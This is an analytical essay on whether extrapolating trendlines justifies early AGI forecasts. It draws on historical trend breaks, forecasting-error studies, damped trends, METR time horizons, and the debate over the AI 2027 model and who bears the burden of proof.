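*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

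The date 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper named the day as a joke, but the fit was serious. The curve typically deviated from the population estimates by about 7 percent, and the date had a statistical uncertainty of five and a half years either way. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his own time, and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 prediction extended the curve by only 4 percent of its length.

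| Year | Fitted curve | People alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

Sources disagree about when the trend broke. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, dates the break to 1961, the year after the paper came out. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. The first account concerns the growth rate and the second the total. On the curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1975 and 3 percent in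 1994. Real growth peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s. By then population had built up a lead, so the total did not fall below the curve until about 1995, and someone who checked only the total would have missed the change for 20 years.

The growth rate fell because people began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended cutting the average family to just above two children and expected the necessary controls to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children without such controls.

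Anyone who understood reproduction could have said in 1960 that the population curve would fail before 2026, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. But they could not have known from this that growth would slow within 15 years. The trend's age would not have helped either, because under Lindy's law a trend that has lasted 1,958 years has only a 1 percent chance of ending in the next 20.

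Slate Star Codex connects the break to economic growth. The time the world economy took to double had also been shrinking for thousands of years, at a rate that would have led to infinite output in the early 21st century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. Alexander offers an explanation he calls very speculative, that both trends came from a loop in which more people made more discoveries, and those discoveries supported more people. Once families stopped growing with their income, people spent extra wealth on tractors, and "tractors can't invent things". He suggests that AI could restore the loop because money could buy AI systems that do research.

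Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development rely on this reasoning. Population growth shows that such a feedback loop can run for a very long time, but that it stops if any one part of it fails. In AI, that part might be the supply of computing power for experiments, which Davidson considers a possible limit.

Ship sizes may be a smaller example of the same thing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that the largest British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

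### Airspeed and birth rates

The airspeed record rose through several generations of technology, each taking over as the previous one reached its limits. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the final one reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. The record has stood since 1976.

The airspeed record's earlier growth was also uneven. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological trends that the group updated until 2020, finds that the record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year after that. Had the later rate continued, the record would now be about 8,600 mph instead of 2,193. A forecaster in the 1960s would have been right to expect engineers to find a way past the limits of the turbojet, but the forecast would still have failed because it also depended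 on customers for the next aircraft. AI has far more paying customers than very fast aircraft had, but the spending limit that Aschenbrenner himself describes is also an economic constraint.

United Nations projections of birth rates erred in the other direction. The falling birth rates that broke the population trend became a trend of their own, which UN demographers repeatedly and wrongly expected to slow. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended last year in South Korea, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

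### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond tested one simple rule on many technologies rather than picking examples to suit an argument. They collected yearly cost records for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they used the previous six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

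Their rule takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost and adds it to the latest value once for each year ahead. They do not assume that costs return to an old trendline after a shock. Each year's surprise stays in the level for good, so the surprises accumulate. If *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, the typical error *τ* years ahead is

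*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term under the square root comes from accumulated surprises, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend itself. The second term is larger when the forecast extends further into the future than the record extends into the past. The formula captured how errors grew with forecast distance, but real errors were larger because one year's surprise tends to carry over into the next. Once adjusted for this, the formula predicted the size of the errors well at almost every distance.

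Costs fell slightly more slowly than long-range forecasts predicted, but for forecasts up to 11 years ahead the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless.

There is a catch for anyone forecasting AI. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with *K* equal to about 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement plus a small constant. Ignoring the constant and the carry-over between years, the typical error as a share of the forecast improvement is

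0.76 × √(1/*τ* + 1/*m*)

The formula can be tested on METR's time horizons. In March 2025 METR had six years of data, which showed a doubling time of seven months. The formula puts the typical error of a forecast 20 months ahead at two thirds of the predicted growth, so a forecast for November 2026 would have been 2.9 doublings, give or take 1.9. The actual figure was about 5.6. That miss was only 1.4 times the typical error, and misses at least that large would occur about one time in six.

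The same calculation for forecasts made now gives very wide ranges.

| Years ahead | Doublings at the 7-month pace, from an 8-year record | Doublings at the 3.6-month pace, from a 3-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 ± 1.4 | 3.3 ± 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 ± 2.1 | 6.7 ± 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.9 ± 3.2 | 13.3 ± 7.7 |

At the faster pace, a two-year forecast starting from a 40-hour horizon gives a central figure of about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. A typical error in either direction would put the actual horizon at a working month or 50 years of work. The trendline still gives the best single guess under this method, but it is a poor basis for a confident date.

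These ranges assume that AI measures are as erratic as the technologies in the sample, which is uncertain. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while AI time horizons have grown by a factor of three to ten each year. METR's series may prove steadier than the formula suggests, but eight years of data is too little to tell.

The sample may also make trendlines look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through a record can't know whether the technology will turn out to be one that would have been dropped.

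Not all AI measures resemble product costs. The closest match is the computing needed to reach a fixed score, which is a kind of cost, and the study's sample already includes chip prices. Training compute is more like a quantity produced, which Farmer and Lafond think is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They give the example of nuclear power, whose output fell far short of what someone extending the trend in 1980 would have expected. Time horizons are neither a cost nor an output, so the study applies to them only by analogy.

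### How often trends jump

A trend can also break because progress suddenly jumps ahead. AI Impacts measured such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 at once, that would be a jump of about 100 years. Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump of more than 100 years that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Such jumps made up only about 1.4 percent of new data points.

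Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found no jumps of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found none when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, although they had only two earlier years to compare it with.

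For AI timelines, though, a ten-year threshold is far too high. At a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress multiplies a time horizon by about 145,000. A horizon that jumped overnight from a working week to a working year would count as only three and a quarter years of progress. The study is therefore some evidence against enormous leaps, but almost none against leaps that would shift an AGI forecast by several years.

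Changes of slope are more relevant. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the invention of printing and every 43 years soon after it. The change in AI's pace in 2024 was smaller than either. A forecaster who extends a short series by several doublings has to allow for another such change, and can't predict the new slope from the old one.

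Sometimes people could have foreseen the break by watching a different trend. Passenger ships had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two pilots flew the Atlantic non-stop at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that aircraft had been improving steadily too. They could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, and then years of progress showed up in it all at once. The sudden jump in automation that Aschenbrenner expects would follow the same pattern.

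The count includes leaps forward but not stalls, which matter just as much to a forecaster. For example, nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

### Straight trends against damped ones

Forecasting researchers have long suspected that trends weaken over time. In 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of a competition in which 21 automatic methods forecast 1,001 time series, mostly sales and economic figures. Methods that extended a straight trend typically overshot when forecasting far ahead.

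Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tried a simple remedy on the same data. They multiplied the trend by a damping factor *φ*, between 0 and 1, at each further step. A forecast *h* steps ahead is then

latest level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*) × latest trend

With *φ* = 1, the trend continues in a straight line. With *φ* = 0.9, the terms in brackets never add up to more than 9, so the forecast gradually flattens. A computer program calculated *φ* for each series from its past values.

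Damping reduced the average error from 18.1 to 16.2 percent. It made little difference one step ahead (8.3 percent against 8.7), but 12 steps ahead it reduced the error from 19.9 to 16.7 percent. Gardner (2015) reports in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that in a later competition with 3,003 series, the fitting procedure damped the trend at least slightly in 84 percent of cases. The only method that beat damping in that competition was equivalent to halving the slope of the straight line. Gardner also cites Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies and markets and found that the largest errors came from expecting growth to accelerate.

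It is unclear whether this means forecasters should damp the AI trendlines. The gain in accuracy from damping came mainly from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. In a subset that Gardner and McKenzie examined by type, most yearly series had strong trends, the procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy barely changed. AI measures look more like these yearly series. But the forecasts went no further than six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead, and typical errors were a fifth of the value or less, which makes the task very different from forecasting a hundredfold rise.

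The losing method was also more conservative than "trust the trendlines", because it extended a straight line on an ordinary axis, not on a log scale. Gardner and McKenzie excluded exponential growth from their tests as "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. METR's line is exponential, so damping it means reducing the number of doublings in each period.

Suppose the best time horizon is 40 hours and has been doubling every 3.6 months, and that each 3.6-month period now has *φ* times as many doublings as the one before.

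| *φ* | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 20 months | none |
| 0.95 | 8 months | 25 months | about 10,000 years of work |
| 0.9 | 9 months | 34 months | about 10 years of work |
| 0.8 | 12 months | never | about 4 months of work |

Mild damping hardly changes the forecast for the next two doublings, but it matters a great deal after five or six. Whether the forecast ever reaches tasks that take a person a working year depends on whether the damping factor *φ* is 0.9 or 0.8, and a short record can't settle which is right. Growth on METR's chart has sped up so far, so fitting *φ* to past data would probably give 1, which means no damping. Anyone who picks a lower value is relying on a judgement about which drivers of the trend will run out.

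Specialists disagree about what to do when a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, as any forecast beyond 2029 does if the data start in 2024. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend damping such a trend towards zero or averaging it with trends in similar series. Gardner considers this too cautious. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and rule changes often leave him with little relevant history. He extends the growth anyway because his knowledge of the airlines' business gives him strong reasons to expect it to continue.

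## Who has to justify a departure from the line

Gardner extends his airline forecasts at full slope because he can say why the growth should continue. In the AGI debate, Alexander asks for such reasons from anyone who expects the trend to stop, while many doubters want believers to show first that the trend leads to AGI. But some of the best-known believers don't expect the line to stay straight either. In their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors gave a large weight to a curve that bends upwards.

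### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In the scenario, an AI company first builds a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Such systems speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. Two models estimated when a superhuman coder might arrive. One started from METR's time horizon at 80% success, then about 15 minutes, and projected when it would reach the length its authors thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that this model gave exponential growth a 45 percent chance, superexponential growth 45 percent and slower growth 10 percent.

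Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, so the date did not come from the model. The scenario was almost finished when METR published its chart. He recalled in the discussion under *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* that the chart had left him slightly relieved, because it pointed to a later date than he had expected.

On the superexponential curve, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, then all the doublings together take

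*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *d*)

With the model's medians of 4.5 months for *T* and 0.9 for *d*, the sum is 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. A physicist who blogs as titotal emphasized this in a long critique in June 2025.

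The date therefore depends largely on *d*. The table starts from 15 minutes in April 2025, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and leaves out the model's speedup from AI's help with research.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) | 100 working years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same time as the last | February 2030 | August 2032 | never |
| 5% less | November 2028 | January 2030 | October 2032 |
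| 10% less (*AI 2027*) | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2029 |
| 20% less | January 2027 | February 2027 | February 2027 |

Raising the required horizon a hundredfold delays the forecast by two and a half years on the straight line, but by only six months on the *AI 2027* curve. Nobody knows what length of task would amount to a superhuman coder, and a forecaster who adopts the curve hardly needs to know. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had picked 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and that the original model included no uncertainty about it.

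METR's data could not have settled the matter. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit about equally well. In one, the time horizon reached infinity by 2030, while in the other it was a few months that year.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the full answer AI Futures Project published in December 2025, agrees that one can draw many lines through the data and reach different conclusions. It rejects the point about nanoseconds, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily AI doubles its horizon depends on how capable it already is. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the date still depends just as much on 0.9.

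titotal had also found a bug, which by itself had made the median nine months too early. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic had pointed out, along with a few problems the authors found themselves, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30. The authors call such revisions normal in a young field, and a 30 percent chance would still matter a great deal. But a model that moves by more than two years when critics check its code can't lend much authority to a particular year.

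### The reasons for expecting a bend

The authors now think they gave the superexponential too little weight, and Lifland puts it at about 90 percent. They offer two main arguments.

One argument is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR's researchers argue this too. The authors think growth is unlikely to stay exponential until just before that point and then shoot up, so they expect it to become faster than exponential earlier.

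Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a difficulty with the end point. METR bases a task's length on the people who succeeded at it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and that an AI succeeds 30% of the time. The AI is far better at the task than people in general, yet its 50% horizon is below an hour. Lifland avoids this by defining a task's length as the time a suitable person would take if they always finished eventually. That definition is cleaner, but METR's data is based on a different one.

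The other argument concerns the skills needed for longer tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes. These latter skills help with every long task and with many steps inside each one, so the authors expect progress in them to come faster.

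Lifland tried to estimate this without knowing what his estimates would imply for the model. His judgment of how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93. The same comparison between weeks and years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *d* stays constant, horizons become infinite after 64 months with a *d* of 0.93, or after 15 months with 0.7. The newer model uses a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data poorly.

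These are real reasons, and the authors explain them more fully than most doubters explain theirs. The reasons are much better evidence that the line will bend than evidence of when it will. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland replied that this is unavoidable until people agree on a trend and on what its levels mean. He added that if he is right, success rates should begin to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, though he thought this was perhaps not happening yet.

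Lifland departs from the straight line downwards as well as upwards. His newer model relates horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, because investment in chips and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates. If AI hasn't automated much of the research within a few years, he expects growth in these inputs to slow, and progress to slow with it.

The curve has forecast fairly well so far. It predicted an 80% horizon of about 10 hours by November 2026, while a straight line with the same first doubling time predicted 5 hours and METR's original seven-month pace predicted less than 2. The best models' 80% horizon is now probably about 8 hours. But a straight line that doubles every 3.9 months also gives 8 hours, so the result supports the choice of a faster pace without showing that the pace is still increasing.

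The curve also has to fit past data. In METR's data, GPT-3, released in mid-2020, has an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Extended backwards, the *AI 2027* curve puts that level in mid-2019, and a steady 4.5-month doubling puts it in late 2021. A steady seven-month doubling comes closest, putting it in early 2020. *AI 2027* gives little weight to such early points, with some justification, because METR measured those models on a different set of very short tasks.

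### Forecasts that moved both ways

The forecasters have often revised their dates. The table gives their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures through January come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

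| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 the dates moved later, as the forecasters corrected their model and judged progress to be slower than in the scenario. In 2026 the dates moved earlier because METR's new tasks and new models implied a shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from 5.5 months to 4.

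He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought was needed to fully automate a company's programming, from three years to one. On a straight line with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He made it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, though no measurement required it.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. They write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolate the uplift minus one, which they assume, as a simple default, grows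 exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace all the programmers. The uplift above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This date depends much more on today's value than on the end point. Raising the end point to the 32 that the full model implies would add less than four months. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Starting instead from 1.04, the bottom of the range that METR measured in an experiment, would delay it to the spring of 2030.

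The update exchanges horizons, which are well measured but hard to interpret, for uplift, which has a fairly clear meaning but is badly measured. That seems sensible, though the measurement of uplift may not improve soon. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that METR struggles to measure uplift because hardly anyone will agree to work without AI. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from getting about the same date from horizons, uplift and company revenue. However, he guessed the parameters for all three, and the update's authors acknowledge in a note that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

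### How heavy is the burden?

The demand that believers prove their case is older than METR's chart. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky examined the common reaction that a forecast of world-changing AI this century is so wild that its arguments "had better be really good". Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had reacted this way himself.

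Karnofsky suggested that this reaction usually assumes a starting probability. Nearly all founders who expect to build the next Google fail, so a founder who expects it has to show what makes this company different. He then looked for a starting probability that would make transformative AI as unlikely as that. One report imagined someone who knows only how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI, and that they haven't succeeded. Its best guesses were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures for those years were more than 10 percent, about 50 percent and about two thirds.

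The gap between the two sets of figures shows how heavy the burden is. Moving from 13 percent to 50 requires evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2060 as if it will not. That is a heavy burden for an argument, but far lighter than the founder's. Karnofsky also found that past hype gave little reason for a heavier one, since experts' expectations had been clearly excessive mainly between 1956 and 1973. He wrote in *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), published on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, that such analyses were meant to rebut "a giant burden of proof", not to serve as forecasts.

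His case doesn't cover the dates now in dispute. He was sceptical of "very imminent forecasts", by which he meant 2036 and earlier, because economic growth had been steady for two centuries.

Lindy's law shows how much heavier the burden of proof is for an early date. Researchers have tried and failed to build AGI for 70 years, since 1956. Under the formula that Alexander applied to the trend, the chance that they succeed within the next three years is 3/(70 + 3), or 4 percent. Raising that to even odds takes evidence that is 23 times as likely if AGI arrives within three years as if it arrives later. The same law gives the trend a good chance of lasting those three years, which is consistent with the first result because the trend can continue without producing AGI.

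Believers can reply, as Karnofsky does, that the age of the attempt shouldn't be measured in calendar years, since most of the effort is recent. But if we measure it in computing, and computing doubles every seven months, the next three years will contain 34 times as much as all the years before, and the formula gives 97 percent. That figure isn't credible, because it treats every unit of computing as equally likely to bring success. The report that Karnofsky cites also took computing into account, and its highest estimate for 2036 was 18 percent.

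How far the trend meets the burden of proof depends on what one would expect if AGI were still distant. METR's chart is strong evidence for someone who thinks horizons could rise this fast only if AGI were close, but almost no evidence for someone who thinks they would have risen just as fast with AGI 20 years off. Epoch AI describes such a disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that expects AGI later than he does partly because it thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

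Rejecting an extrapolation doesn't commit anyone to a late date, either, because the date a worthless method gives may be too early or too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, wrote a 2021 essay called "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". It attacked forecasts made by estimating how much computing a brain does and then working out when machines will match it, as Moravec did when he arrived at 2010. Yet Karnofsky pointed out that Yudkowsky expected AI to come sooner than the forecasts he was attacking.

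### Borrowed authority

Calling a starting point the outside view doesn't settle who has to give an argument. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally, after reading the research on superforecasters. By June 2021, he thought the term was doing more harm than good and advised dropping it. Most of the evidence for the outside view came from comparing a case with many similar ones whose outcomes were known. Forecasters had since stretched the term to cover loose analogies, deference to experts and a dislike of strange conclusions, which gained credibility from the name without the same evidence behind them.

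Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who argued that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AI take off. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if we had seen many such events.

His complaint also applies to *AI 2027*. Its model included a constant chosen by intuition, but many readers took the model for an extrapolation of data. Its authors added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

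### The doubters' case in 2025

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who have both worked on the theory of AI alignment, debated the step from trend to AGI in 2025. Demski gave roughly even odds that AI would be improving itself without limit by 2029. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen tries to write out the reasoning of people this confident. In his version, AI may still do badly at truly novel or creative tasks, but because it keeps learning new tasks, current research will soon produce AI that can do those as well. He asks what justifies this induction.

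He believes that a powerful mind depends on many ideas about how to learn and think, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. On this view, a longer list of tasks that AI can do is little evidence that it has the missing ideas. He pointed out that the models needed far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything the models know could do much more with it.

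Demski began with a trendline much like Aschenbrenner's. He rated GPT-1 at elementary-school level, GPT-3 at high-school level and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, at graduate level, and said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learned from text that people wrote, so a halt somewhere in the human range would not be a coincidence. Demski conceded that this defeats the argument as he had stated it.

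He kept his conclusion but changed his argument for it. A model trained only to imitate text is limited by what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because the model can find solutions that no person has written. Companies had changed methods twice in about two years when the old one was no longer enough, and he expected them to do so again. He also argued that AI doesn't need every human ability, because if it becomes good enough at AI research, it can help find whatever is still missing.

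This is a much better argument than the school grades, and it is no longer an extrapolation, because it depends on how training works and how companies respond to obstacles. One of Benson-Tilsen's premises has since weakened. Demski had agreed with him that models handled novel mathematics badly and that their errors only became harder to spot with each version, but models have now proved important new theorems. Mathematics has the most checkable answers, though, so Demski's account predicts success there first. It doesn't predict how soon models will succeed at work that nobody can check.

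*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* makes a related objection to *AI 2027*. It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, including having important new ideas, which takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD. Extending METR's trendline to tasks of that length puts AGI between about 2030 and 2040. Predicting superintelligence before 2030 requires the further assumption that AI will speed up AI research, and the post objects, "This is no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument."

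The author also called the addition subtly circular. AI that helps people try engineering ideas faster will bring AGI sooner only if trying many such ideas leads to AGI, which was the point at issue. The author thought other outside views also counted against early dates. For instance, if markets expected AGI by 2030, interest rates should have been very high. Readers attacked this argument, and the author soon agreed that interest rates were not reliable evidence either.

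One reader thought that anyone who expected progress to stop now had to say why, because in about five years just this kind of research had taken machines that couldn't talk and made them able to write programs and give advice. This is a fair reply to the author's further claim that progress had been slowing and might stall. It doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because progress might continue in the same way and still stop short of AGI.

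The author admitted error in 2026 without giving reasons, but had said in 2025 that a change of mind would take mainly new insights from AI, and also METR's results holding up. Both happened. METR has since found that AI's help probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so half of the supposedly circular argument now has evidence behind it. The retraction counts heavily against the prediction of a stall but less against the logical point, because *AI 2027* did go beyond METR's line and superintelligence has not arrived.

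### A rule for dividing the burden

These disputes suggest that a steady trend justifies presuming the measured quantity will keep growing at about the same rate for a modest period. Anyone who predicts faster or slower growth should give a reason. The presumption doesn't support the claim that some level of the quantity amounts to AGI, which needs its own argument.

The rule applies equally to Ge, Bastani and Bastani, who departed downwards from METR's line, and to *AI 2027*, which departed upwards. Both gave reasons that others could examine. The rule also separates two claims in the 2025 post. Its author had to justify expecting a stall, but offered little beyond an impression that chatbots weren't becoming more useful. The author didn't have to justify refusing to equate a month-long horizon with superintelligence, because it was up to those who believed in that link to establish it.

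There is no formula for how long a "modest time" is. Farmer and Lafond found that errors grow quickly once a forecast runs further than the record behind it, so the presumption in favor of a pace that dates from 2024 is weak beyond 2028 or 2029. Even within that range, the presumption is only a starting point, and METR's original line soon proved far too low.

Believers can object that, under this rule, doubters can always say that the link to AGI is still missing, whatever level the measured quantity reaches. The link may become undeniable only when AGI exists, and people have to make decisions before then. AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all long commitments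 is acting on the chance that it is near. AI Futures Project concludes that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, adds that he was suitably uncertain about dates but much too confident in his philosophical conclusions.

The point about decisions is right. Showing that the other side has the burden of proof doesn't justify planning as though early AGI were either impossible or certain. The 2025 post warns that people who plan as though it were certain would waste their opportunities if AGI came after 2040, and would look foolish for having raised a false alarm. Doubters can avoid endless retreat by saying beforehand which results would change their minds, as that post does.

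Doubters object too, saying that the rule is too generous to the line. People notice the charts that rise smoothly and argue about those. There is no chart of originality or research judgement to compare with METR's, so the presumption favours whatever has been measured, which tends to be the work that is easiest to train for. Even a forecast limited to the measured quantity then draws attention to the part of AI that is improving fastest.

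This objection doesn't make next year's time horizon less likely to follow the trend, but it is a good reason to treat the link to AGI as a separate claim and to ask for evidence about the abilities nobody has plotted. Lifland gives a better argument for doubting the trend itself, which is that growth in investment and research staff has to slow within a few years unless AI takes over much of the work. This is a reason to expect the trend to slow around then if AI hasn't taken over that work, but it doesn't support expecting the trend to stop next year.
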